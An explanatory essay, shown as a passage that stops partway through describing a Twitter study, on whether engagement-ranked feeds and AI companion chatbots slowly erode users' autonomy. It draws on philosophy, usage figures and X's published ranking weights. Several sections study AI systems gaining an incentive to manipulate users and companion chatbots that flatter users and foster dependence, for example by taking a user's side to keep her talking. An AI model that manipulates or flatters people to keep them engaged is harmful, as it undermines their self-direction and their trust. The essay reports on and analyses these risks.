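# Algorithmic feeds, AI companions and the slow loss of human autonomy

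## What is the slow loss of autonomy that feeds and AI companions are said to cause?

Social media platforms use software to choose which posts and videos each person sees. AI companions are chatbots that people talk to roughly as they would to a friend or a partner. Some researchers and writers argue that both kinds of software are gradually weakening people's ability to direct their own lives. Their argument is about everyday use of products that mostly work as their makers intend, so it doesn't depend on accidents or malicious machines. The evidence so far is patchy, and it is still an open question whether the argument is true.

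An invented but ordinary day illustrates the argument. A woman wakes up and opens a social media app to answer a friend's message. Before she gets to it, she scrolls past about thirty posts that the app's software picked from thousands. At lunch a notification brings her back, and she watches short videos for twenty-five minutes, though she had meant to go for a walk. In the evening she quarrels with her sister and then tells a companion chatbot all about it. Within seconds it replies warmly, takes her side and asks how she feels now, so she keeps typing. She had thought of ringing a friend, but by the time she stops it is late and she no longer feels the need.

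Nobody coerced her, and she could have closed either app at any moment. Nothing terrible happened. She may well have had a good day, and perhaps she learned a recipe from one of the videos and went to bed calmer. The claim is that if days like this repeated for years across a large part of the population, people would direct their own attention, feelings and choices less and less, without anyone being able to point to a moment when they lost something.

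Feeds and AI companions cause a slow loss of autonomy only if they change what people do, feel or want, rather than cater to existing habits and wishes. Heavy use alone is not enough. The change must also conflict with something the person cares about, or it is only a new habit. And the effects must last or add up, which is what researchers mean by accumulative risk. Many people accept that feeds change behaviour but deny that this leaves anyone worse off. In their view, a woman who scrolls instead of taking the walk she said she wanted likes scrolling and didn't really want the walk.

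### What autonomy means

The *International AI Safety Report* is a research review produced by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe autonomy as a capacity for self-rule, meaning that a person can choose goals in line with their own values and act on them. They divide it into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are their own and did not come from manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Both depend on competence, which includes understanding, planning and self-regulation. Without it, a person can't properly judge their own reasons or follow through on a decision.

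A person can lack either agency or authenticity without lacking the other. Someone who keeps picking up the phone against their own resolutions may have authentic values but lack the agency to spend the evening as they want. Agency is not the problem for someone who energetically and skillfully pursues a goal they were deceived into adopting, because what they lack is authenticity. A study that finds a problem of one kind is therefore little evidence about the other, which is easy to forget when reading a headline that technology "undermines autonomy".

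People can rely on something outside themselves without losing autonomy. Someone who lets an app pick the music while they cook has decided what deserves their attention. Bengio and colleagues note that supportive relationships can strengthen autonomy by building confidence and encouraging people to act of their own volition, but they regard AI companions as a more ambiguous case. In the invented day above, the effect on the woman's autonomy depends largely on whether the evening conversation left her readier to speak to her sister or gave her a reason to put it off.

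Autonomy is also different from feeling autonomous. Self-Determination Theory, a body of psychological research on motivation, stresses a person's sense of ownership over their actions. That sense matters, and researchers can study it by asking people about it. But a person might feel full ownership of a desire that somebody else planted, and successful manipulation would presumably feel like that, though what counts as manipulation is disputed. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no consensus definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, so their definition is one reasonable choice among several.

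### The systems, and how many people use them

A recommender system is software that uses predictions about a user to select and order items for them from a large pool. The items may be songs, products, films or news stories. A feed is the stream of posts or videos that a platform shows a user. It is algorithmic if it is ordered by predictions and chronological if it is ordered by time. Platforms often predict engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes and replies, and rank items to increase it. Engagement does not measure whether people were glad afterwards about what they did.

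The best-known totals for social media users come from Simon Kemp (2026), who has compiled a series of global internet statistics since 2011. Kemp counted 5.79 billion social media "user identities" in April 2026, equal to 69.9% of the world's population. Some people hold several accounts and some accounts belong to no individual, so the true number of people is probably lower. By October the total had reached 5.81 billion, according to Meltwater's *Digital 2027 Report* (2026), the next edition in the series. Alex Veiga (2026) of the Associated Press reports in *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used Facebook, Instagram, Messenger or WhatsApp in the third quarter of 2026. That figure comes from Meta and includes people who only send messages and never look at a feed.

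Time spent is harder to measure than the number of accounts. According to the same October edition, the world average was 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media and short videos, or about two and three-quarter hours a day. The Turkish newspaper Güneş reported this figure in *Dünya ortalamasını 7 saat aştık! Haftada 26 saat sosyal medyadayız* (2026). The average in Turkey was seven hours a week higher. People now spend some of this time following the news. Hutchinson (2026), in *Social media is the leading source of news, per Reuters*, describes survey findings that people rely on social media for news more than on television or news websites.

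An AI companion is a chatbot designed or used for an emotional or social relationship. Some companion apps offer a character who plays the user's friend or lover, and Bengio and colleagues report that some of these apps have tens of millions of active users. They also cite research in which people formed relationships with ordinary chatbots by accident while using them for work. Counting only the users of companion apps therefore misses an unknown number of people.

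The number of people who use chatbots of any kind is a very loose upper limit on the number who use AI companions. Kemp estimated that generative AI tools had 2.42 billion active users in April 2026, more than double the figure of a year before, but again warned that users may not be unique people. By October, 3.24 billion people were using AI tools each month, according to TRT Haber's *Türkiye’de sosyal medya kullanımı haftada 26 saati geçti*. Most of them are not looking for a companion. In the survey that Kemp draws on, which covers online adults in 54 large economies, 58.8% of AI users said they use it to find information. But 37.8% said they use it to get advice on problems, which was the second most common answer and popular in every age group. The survey doesn't separate practical problems from personal ones.

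Some people regularly use AI companions for reasons other than loneliness. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a survey of 404 regular users in which enjoyment and curiosity were the most common reasons for continuing. Passing the time, reducing stress and wanting a chatbot's company were less common.

### Where the worry comes from

The oldest part of the argument dates from 1971, when Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, published the essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". In the extracts reprinted by the blog Conversable Economist (2015), Simon starts with a neighbour's two pet rabbits, which have turned out to be male and female. As rabbits multiply, lettuce soon becomes scarce. Information likewise uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Somebody or something then has to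 allocate that limited attention.

Simon concluded from this that an information system relieves the people around it only if it takes in more information than it puts out, and that designers should aim to cut the time people must spend receiving information. A modern recommender system easily meets the first condition, since it sifts an enormous pool of posts down to a few dozen. But its aim differs from the one Simon proposed. A platform that sells advertising has reason to want people to spend more time receiving information, and a feed with no last page never finishes informing them.

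Simon was not especially alarmed. He thought common sense protected people from the worst of their information environment, and gave as an example his father's rule of never signing anything while the salesman is in the room. The delay gives a slow thinker time to find the flaw in the salesman's argument. This is good advice, but it is hard to see how to apply it to a feed, where there is nothing to sign and the next video starts before the viewer has thought about the last one.

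Nearly half a century later, the former Google strategist James Williams (2018) treated scarce attention as a question of freedom in *Stand Out of Our Light*. Williams, who had left the industry to study philosophy at Oxford, argued that digital products compete to capture people's attention when they should support people's intentions. He described three losses, each deeper than the last. People lose the "spotlight" when something redirects their thoughts or actions in the moment, as with the twenty-five minutes at lunch. They lose the "starlight" when, over a longer time, they lose sight of their higher goals and values. The worst loss is that of the "daylight", when the capacities needed to have goals at all, including reflection and self-regulation, wear away. Daylight is mostly what the safety report calls competence.

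To explain the deepest kind of loss, Williams borrowed the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's phrase about being able to "want what we want to want". A smoker can crave a cigarette and also wish not to crave it, and that wish gives the smoker a reason to resist. Williams feared that constant persuasion could weaken such wishes, leaving people with impulses but no settled view about which to follow. This idea is hard to test, and Williams presented the book as more exploration than argument.

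Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, traced the loss mainly to technology companies' business model. In the Harvard Gazette interview *High tech is watching you* (2019), she defined surveillance capitalism as the one-sided claiming of private experience as raw material for data about behaviour. Companies turn the data into predictions and sell these to businesses that want to know what people will do next. They compete to make better predictions, and in Zuboff's account they eventually found that this meant intervening in the behaviour itself, with subtle cues, rewards and punishments. In her view, people lose the "right to the future tense", the ability to picture a future for oneself and act towards it. She also held that users could not object because the companies made sure they wouldn't notice.

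Zuboff's charge is stronger than Simon's. Simon's 1971 essay attributes the shortage of attention to the abundance of information and blames no one, while Zuboff describes firms with a motive to steer people and the means to try. But companies spend heavily on many things that barely affect their customers' behavior, so experiments are needed to find out how well feeds steer people.

AI safety researchers came to the subject later, having mostly studied the misuse of powerful systems and loss of control over them. Companions drew their attention to everyday use. In October 2025, an interim update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) listed emotional dependence and the reinforcement of harmful beliefs among the suggested risks of companions, alongside possible benefits for loneliness and depression. For the full 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed their scope and dropped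 topics such as privacy, bias and copyright, but gave human autonomy its own section, next to the one on jobs. The topic is closely related to what some researchers call gradual disempowerment, the idea that humanity as a whole could lose its influence in small steps.

The review covers general-purpose AI, including chatbots and companions but mostly not the ranking software behind social media feeds. Applying its definition of autonomy to feeds is an extension, if a natural one. The review says that damage to individuals could build up across economic, political and social systems until it crosses some threshold, but that such possibilities "remain highly speculative" and nobody yet has good methods for detecting them.

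### Four terms for reading the studies

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign treatments, such as a chronological or an algorithmic feed, by chance. The groups therefore start out alike on average, and researchers can attribute a later difference to the treatment if it is larger than chance would produce. Bengio and colleagues cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

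A correlation means only that two things tend to occur together. For instance, some studies find that heavy users of AI companions are lonelier. Companions might make people lonely, lonely people might seek out companions, or something else, such as a recent divorce, might lead to both.

A standard deviation measures how widely people differ from the average, and researchers use it as a common unit to compare effects on different things, such as mood and political opinion. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.1 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 would move them to about the 69th.

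A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fits reasonably well with a study's data. If researchers could repeat the study many times and calculate the usual 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect. The width matters most when a study finds no statistically significant effect. If the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, any average effect is probably tiny. If it runs from −0.4 to 0.5, a large harm and a large benefit both remain possible.

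## When does influence on a person's choices take away autonomy?

An experiment can show that a feed keeps people watching for longer, but not whether the extra time reduces their autonomy. That depends on what autonomy requires, and philosophers have proposed several tests, which can give different answers in the same case. Suppose a man called Sam opens a video app at nine o'clock, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and puts his phone down at midnight. Nobody lied to him, and nothing stopped him from leaving.

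### Would he stand behind the desire?

The best-known test comes from Harry Frankfurt. Williams borrowed his phrase about wanting what we want to want. Sam may want another video and also wish that he didn't, like a smoker who wishes he didn't crave a cigarette. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), Frankfurt held that people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they wholeheartedly want to act on. Accounts of this kind are called hierarchical. Frankfurt was writing about freedom of the will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy.

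On this test, watching three hours of videos doesn't by itself show whether Sam is autonomous. If he thinks at eleven o'clock that he ought to stop but keeps watching, he is acting on a desire he would disown, so he isn't governing himself. If he enjoyed watching people restore rusty tools and would gladly do it again, he is autonomous, even if other people think the evening was silly.

But Sam may well have no opinion either way until the battery runs low. Gerald Dworkin, who held a similar view, dropped the demand that people actually identify with their desires and required instead that they be able to ask whether they do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* explain. So it matters whether Sam could have stepped back at half past ten and asked himself if he wanted this. Dworkin also required "procedural independence", which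 the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* describes as reflection free of manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning.

That condition helps with the objection that a desire about a desire has no obvious claim to more authority than the desire itself. Sam's wish to be in bed by ten may have come from a podcast about productivity. If he has to check that wish against a still higher one, the checking never ends. He may also give different answers if he is asked at nine, at eleven or the next morning, when it is easy to regret staying up because he has already had the fun.

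### Where the desire came from, and what surrounded it

John Christman, who wrote the Stanford entry on autonomy, is among the philosophers who look at a desire's history. Roughly, a desire is Sam's own if he would accept the way he came to have it. Suppose he learns that he likes tool restoration because the app tried hundreds of subjects on him and he lingered on that one. He might shrug, since he found his favourite band in much the same way. He might instead feel that someone had installed a hobby in him. The historical test can catch a case that Frankfurt's misses, a person who happily endorses a desire that somebody planted. (Whether recommender systems really do change what people want is a matter for formal models and experiments.)

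Every taste has a history, and most people didn't approve theirs in advance. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that accounts based on how a preference formed struggle to find a non-arbitrary way to separate the histories that defeat autonomy from ordinary causes. They also describe a test from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza that depends less on a person's past. The test is whether the person understands the reasons for and against what they are doing, and whether those reasons can change what they do. Sam would presumably stop for a fire alarm, but if the thought of a six o'clock start has no effect on him, he has less control than he seems to.

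Relational accounts also consider Sam's circumstances. Some defenders hold that people lack autonomy if others constrain them too heavily while they form their desires and plans, even if they chose that situation. Others stress the opportunities a social environment offers or withholds. If Sam's friends arrange everything through the app and his town has nowhere to go after work, his evening was less his own than if he had turned down three invitations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a problem with the first, stricter view. Someone may freely and rationally choose to live under another's authority, as in a strict religious order, and a theory that denies them autonomy starts to count only the lives the theorist approves of as autonomous.

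All these tests can apply to one activity or to a whole life. An addicted smoker may be unable to control their smoking and still be an autonomous person in general. Similarly, even if Sam failed every test that evening, it wouldn't show that Sam lacks autonomy in general. People who fear a slow loss of autonomy also need to show that repeated failures in one activity weaken the capacity for self-rule elsewhere.

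### Manipulation as hidden influence

Most complaints about feeds also accuse someone, usually of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), the most cited account of online manipulation, defines it as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that targets and exploits weaknesses in how they decide. Persuaders offer reasons and coercers remove acceptable options, but both act openly. A manipulated person doesn't know what is influencing them and couldn't easily find out, so they may pursue ends they didn't choose or act for reasons that aren't their own.

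Susser and colleagues argue that the basic harm is to the process of deciding, so good results don't remove it. If the app secretly made its selection duller after ten minutes so that Sam got bored and went to bed, this would wrong him a little even though it helped him keep to his plan. They accept that a large enough benefit could justify such secret influence.

A nudge, such as putting the salad in front of the lasagne, changes how options appear in a way that predictably alters behaviour, without forbidding any of them or much changing the economic incentives. In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) described a networked kind of nudge that adjusts to the individual's behaviour and to patterns across the whole population, and sends data back to the designer for other uses. She compared a speed hump, which never changes and slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with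 the navigation in Google Maps. If a driver ignores the suggested route, the software works out a new one from the car's position and live traffic.

Yeung doubted that consent could make this acceptable. She cited an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policies they accept. Agreeing to share data also doesn't mean agreeing to be deceived.

Hiddenness is a weak basis for the charge, though, because manipulation is often obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as familiar kinds that are hard not to notice. A notification that Sam's friends are all watching something is just as easy to notice. The philosopher Robert Noggle's rival account fits Sam better. Noggle defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, either a false belief or a choice against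 one's own better judgement. At eleven o'clock, Sam may knowingly be making the second kind of mistake.

Manipulation doesn't always take away autonomy either. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, imagine an app called Breakthrough that keeps prompting its users to question social convention and settle their own goals. A devoted user drops several old friends to train for a triathlon, and endorses this on reflection. They argue that she seems manipulated, yet passes the usual tests of autonomy. Readers may disagree that she is manipulated; perhaps she is just persuaded. But their practical conclusion doesn't depend on this example. Researchers who show that a technology is manipulative still have to investigate separately whether its users have lost autonomy.

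### What if nobody intended it?

The engineers of Sam's app may simply have trained software to predict what he will watch, without instructing it to exploit anyone. For cases like this, *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) breaks manipulation into four elements: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. For example, software rewarded for watch time can increase its reward by showing Sam cliffhangers that make him more inclined to keep watching. The system may never learn to act on this incentive. The danger is greater when training counts rewards over a longer period, because no single recommendation can get someone addicted but a long series might.

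Intent is harder to establish. Carroll and colleagues propose that a system intends an effect if it can be understood as planning how that effect serves its objective. One sign would be that it changes its methods to maintain its influence when the old ones stop working. This definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a cliffhanger the system happened to show while trying things at random. It does not attribute a mind to the software or excuse its designers. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure intent in this sense.

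Influence is covert when people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Asking them is an unreliable check, since they may be wrong about how it works or agree with whatever the question suggests. Carroll and colleagues lean towards thinking that manipulation must be covert, because someone who knows about an influence is either persuaded if they assent or coerced if they don't. Sam seems to be a counterexample. He knows that the app is keeping him there and would rather it didn't, so he isn't persuaded, but he isn't coerced either, because he could easily close it.

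Identifying harm means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The alternative could be a chronological feed, a rival's app or no app at all. Sam might have gone to bed, or he might have watched television until one. Somebody still has to judge which differences count as harm, and better data won't settle that because it is a question about values.

The older definitions of manipulation are hardest to apply to software when they require intent. An algorithm that tests many notifications and keeps the ones that bring people back may settle on the same ones a human manipulator would have chosen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses. One can drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and deny that the software manipulates anyone. Two intermediate options are to call the influence "manipulation-like" or to treat carelessness as the fault.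 Michael Klenk defines manipulators as people who don't care whether their methods reveal good reasons to the target, which could cover a designer who optimises watch time and never checks how the system achieves it.

Chatbots raise the same problem. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, suggest describing the mechanism behind a model's behaviour without making claims about its mind. A model's output may look manipulative because its training text contained manipulation, because training rewarded it, or because the model is following instructions. This is a sensible way to study the behaviour, though they admit that it avoids the question of whether such systems have intentions. That question may matter a great deal for blame and for law, but it matters much less for Sam's autonomy, because the same videos in the same order would have kept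 him up whoever or whatever chose them.

### Don't editors, friends and shops do this too?

People have always chosen from options that others arranged. Editors decide what goes on the front page, shops put sweets by the till, and friends talk each other into a third drink. In 1958 the economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared the target of advertising to a man attacked by demons who made him crave silk shirts one day and orange squash another. Defenders of advertising later replied that it seldom manipulates anyone, and Michael Phillips gathered a large body of evidence that critics had vastly overestimated its power. Critics who make Galbraith's complaint about algorithmic feeds risk overestimating their power too.

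Selection can also serve autonomy. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that people with limited time and attention may find it easier to act on their own aims when software removes irrelevant options. They add that deferring to good sources is often a way of responding to reasons, and that a recommender might even show people their own tastes more accurately than introspection. If Sam had wanted to learn to sharpen a chisel, a good recommender would have saved him an hour of searching.

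Another objection is that calling Sam's preference inauthentic is paternalistic. Respect for autonomy is supposed to protect people from others who think they know better, and this label lets a critic bypass that protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Sarah Skwire's complaint that two economists who wrote about manipulative marketing showed contempt for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Critics may also be reacting to what Sam chose to do, since few would worry if he had stayed up reading a Russian novel.

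The best answer to this objection is to rely on Sam's own standards. Carroll and colleagues suggest that platforms could ask people how much time they want to spend next month, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Outsiders then don't have to rank novels above videos. But this approach favours what Sam plans over what he enjoys, and it isn't obvious that his plans better reflect what he really wants. Some people make resolutions mainly because they feel they should. The objection therefore defeats any argument based on what Sam watched, but it is much weaker against one based on his repeated, failed attempts to watch less.

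Critics usually answer the comparison with editors and shops by saying that feeds are personalised, vast in scale, opaque and constantly adjusting, but some of these replies are better than others.

Personalisation becomes a problem when it targets a person's weak points. Tailoring alone can't be the problem, because a close friend tailors advice better than any app. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal documents that allegedly described Facebook's ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this ability to target advertisements.

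The number of people an app reaches affects how much power the company has, but it has little bearing on Sam's autonomy, because he would have been up just as late if he were the only user. Television also reached millions, but the relevant difference is that all its viewers saw the same programme and could argue about it, whereas a company that personalises everything may be unable to reconstruct what each person saw.

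The way the app chooses videos is hidden, but editorial meetings are private too, and openness may not help much. If the app showed Sam a notice saying that it had picked each video to keep him watching, he might still watch for three hours.

The strongest reply is that a feed constantly adjusts. A shop can't rearrange its shelves each time a customer looks away, so the customer can learn where the sweets are and take another aisle, whereas a feed can respond to whatever Sam does to resist it. Google Maps also adjusts constantly, but few drivers feel that it takes away their autonomy, because they chose the destination. The feed's adjustment is troubling because it serves a target that Sam didn't set and might reject.

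### What a study would have to tell apart

Evidence that a feed or chatbot changed someone's behaviour shows influence. To call that influence manipulation, researchers also need to know something about how it worked, such as whether it relied on a weakness or would still have worked if the person had understood it. Influence or manipulation takes away autonomy only if it conflicts with the person's own values.

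Heavy use is similarly ambiguous because it can be a habit or a dependence. Sam may open the app every night as automatically as he makes coffee, and this habit is compatible with every test above if he could change it and sees no reason to. Dependence involves craving or reliance that persists even when using the app harms him or no longer gives him much. The number of hours he spends on it can't distinguish the two, but it helps to know whether he has tried to cut down and what happened when he did.

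A person can hand over a choice and still control it. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's view that civilisation advances by increasing the number of operations people can perform without thinking. It also warns that people need practice at deliberating to stay good at it. Pilots, for example, use autopilot but still know how to fly. Sam is delegating if he sets the aim, can tell when the results are poor and can take the choice back. If he has lost those abilities, or no longer thinks to use them, he has surrendered the choice. The two can look identical on a particular evening. The difference would show if the app recommended something bad for him, or if a chatbot led him to a judgement at odds with his own values, which some researchers call situational disempowerment.

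## How does a feed choose what to show, and what is it built to maximise?

Sam's app constantly adjusts to him, and the worry is that it adjusts towards a target he didn't set. Companies tend to describe that target loosely, as relevance or entertainment. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that an aim like entertainment doesn't help decide which post to show someone at a given moment. The software needs a number for every post, and engagement provides one because platforms record it continuously.

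Most social media feeds follow roughly the same steps. The details are clearest for X, formerly Twitter, which published ranking code in 2023 and has published much more in 2026.

### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

Twitter's users wrote about 400 million posts a day, by the same paper's estimate, but each read only a few hundred, so the software first has to narrow the selection. X (2026) describes this process in the notes to its May 2026 code. When Sam opens the "For You" feed, the system fetches the list of accounts he follows and a record of what he recently liked, replied to and shared. It then collects candidate posts, including recent ones from the accounts he follows. To find others, a model turns Sam's history and each post into long lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match his. A post about chisels can therefore reach Sam even if he follows no woodworkers.

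Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts Sam has already seen, and posts with muted words or from muted accounts. His explicit choices are guaranteed to take effect at this stage, but later they are mostly used to make predictions.

For each remaining post, a transformer (the kind of neural network behind chatbots) estimates how likely Sam is to take various actions. X's May list has fifteen, including liking, replying, reposting, opening the author's profile and lingering on the post. Four are negative: marking the post "not interested", and muting, blocking or reporting. X has removed the hand-written rules about what makes a post relevant, so the model learns from Sam's behaviour that he likes tools.

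The system combines the predictions into one score and then adjusts it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted walkthrough of the August 2026 code, describes the adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts Sam doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from accounts he does follow. The system may lift a post from a small account to around slot 15 to give new authors some chance of an audience.

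The software narrows a few thousand candidate posts to the best 50. Further checks remove some for reasons such as spam or gore, leaving 35 for Sam to see. The software also mixes in advertisements, and it may reorder posts to keep them away from unsuitable content. If he refreshes within three minutes, he may get more posts from the same batch.

### How an angry post wins

The main formula is short:

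score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

The platform chooses the weights, and the model supplies the probabilities. Suppose the candidates for Sam's feed are a clear guide to sharpening a chisel and a stranger's post calling everyone in his town an idiot. If asked, Sam would say he wanted more posts like the guide. The probabilities below are invented, but the weights are from August 2026. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives most of them, and the one for "not interested" comes from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code with an AI's help.

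| Predicted action | Weight | Chisel guide: probability | Chisel guide: points | Insult: probability | Insult: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 30% | 0.150 | 5% | 0.025 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 12% | 0.600 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.5% | 0.100 | 1% | 0.200 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.5% | −0.216 |
| Report | −234 | 0% | 0 | 0.05% | −0.117 |
| Total | | | 0.257 | | 0.492 |

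The insult ranks above the guide because Sam is likely to argue with it. It scores 0.369 even after the 25% reduction for posts from strangers. The formula treats a furious reply the same as a delighted one.

A small change in one prediction would reverse this result. If the model predicted a 1% chance of Sam pressing "not interested" instead of 0.5%, the insult's score would fall to 0.207 after the discount and the guide would rank above it. An angry post does well under this formula when the people it annoys tend to reply and rarely ask to see less of it.

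These weights multiply the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take each action. The formula doesn't count what other people have already done, so some people were wrong to divide 234 by 0.5 and claim that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights because their tiny probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the total.

### The published weights, old and current

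Facebook's best-known weights date from 2018, when it rebuilt its News Feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", to favour conversation over passive scrolling. According to internal documents that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021, a like earned one point, a reaction emoji or plain reshare five, and a substantial comment 30. But people also comment on posts that annoy them. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about political opponents were substantially more likely to be shared. They also cite a press report that Facebook's own researchers warned the company in 2018 that its algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. Facebook has since changed its weights.

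Twitter's 2023 release is also out of date, though people still quote its numbers as current. The main code left out the weights, as NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics explains in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, but readers found them in an accompanying file. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists a like at 0.5, a reply at 13.5 and a reply that the author then engages with at 75. The marketing firm PostEverywhere lists the penalties from the same file. The NYU centre reported a higher figure for replies, equal to 27 reposts, perhaps because it saw an earlier version. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* notes that the file changed once soon after its release.

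X promised to keep that code up to date but didn't, according to Social Media Today. In January 2026 it published code for a new system built on its Grok model. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the social scientist Gregor Wiedemann judged the release less transparent than it might seem, because a trained model now controls the selection. X answered part of that criticism on 13 August by adding the working weights, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. X has since changed some of those weights.

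| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 (20 between mutual followers) | 20 between mutual followers |
| Copy the link | – | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with mutes and blocks) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The December column relies on Mick's reading, and a dash or a missing figure means only that these accounts don't give one. The years are only roughly comparable, because the model behind the predictions has also changed. With the 2023 weights, and leaving out copied links, the insult in Sam's feed would have scored about 1.09 and the chisel guide 0.21 before any adjustments. That ratio is roughly five to one, compared with less than two to one under the August weights.

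X has also begun to label posts written mainly to get replies. According to its description of the label, predicted replies don't count towards such a post's ranking. Mick couldn't confirm that this is live, because the last switch isn't in the public code. Outsiders can read the weights but not the whole system, and the weights give them little information about what the model has learned to predict.

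### When the target is watching

Video platforms rely more on viewing time. In 2012 YouTube switched from ranking videos by clicks to ranking them by watch time, to favour videos that people keep watching over ones they open and abandon. This was an improvement, because people may click on a misleading thumbnail but are unlikely to watch the video for ten minutes. An internal TikTok document that the New York Times obtained in 2021 described a score that combined predicted likes and comments with predicted viewing time. The document is five years old, so TikTok may rank videos differently now.

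Ranking by viewing time has its own bias, towards long videos. Suppose Sam would watch a one-minute sharpening tip to the end. He has a 30% chance of finishing a twenty-minute restoration video, and otherwise gives up after half a minute. His expected viewing time is one minute for the tip and 6.35 minutes for the restoration. A system that ranked by time alone would choose the restoration, even if the tip was what he needed.

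Watching is also a more ambiguous signal than liking, because Sam has to act to like a video but can watch one that plays automatically without doing anything. X gives viewing time little weight by comparison. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing added 0.004 points, so 125 seconds counted as much as a like with a predicted probability of 100%.

### Why more engagement can mean less benefit

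Platforms earn more from advertising when people stay longer. But *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness would have trouble telling what they want. It compares the platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loves crisps or hopes somebody will move the bowl.

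Their model splits the user in two. An impulsive self reacts to each item at once, and with probability *p* it simply carries on to the next. If the item doesn't grip it, a reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets a value *v* from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability *q*. Every item also costs *W*, the worth of whatever else the person could be doing. Once the reflective self has had enough, the remaining items bring only that cost. This gives two formulas for an average visit:

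items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

With *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.9, a user whose impulsive self has no pull (*p* = 0) views 10 items on average and gains 10 units of benefit. If the platform finds more gripping material and *p* rises to 0.9, the average visit grows to 19 items and the benefit drops to 1. If the platform instead finds better material, which holds the reflective self's interest for 19 items with no impulsive pull, visits are just as long but the benefit is 19. A platform that records only the length of visits can't tell these two situations apart.

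If *p* rises a little further, past about 0.91, the expected benefit turns negative and the reflective self stops opening the app. The company sees engagement climb steadily until the user leaves. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among a platform's heaviest users.

Gripping content isn't bad in itself. In another of their examples, the more gripping items are also more enjoyable, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. They say social media can be like crisps or salad, depending on what the platform serves.

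The model assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real ones, which is as debatable here as it was for Sam's plans. It also assumes that people can judge in advance whether a visit will be worth it. It shows that more engagement doesn't always mean more benefit to users, but not how often the two differ. Finding that out requires asking users about the posts they actually get.

### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

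Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025). The participants came from an online crowd-working site, used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown them and hid those tweets from view. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed for comparison. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance.

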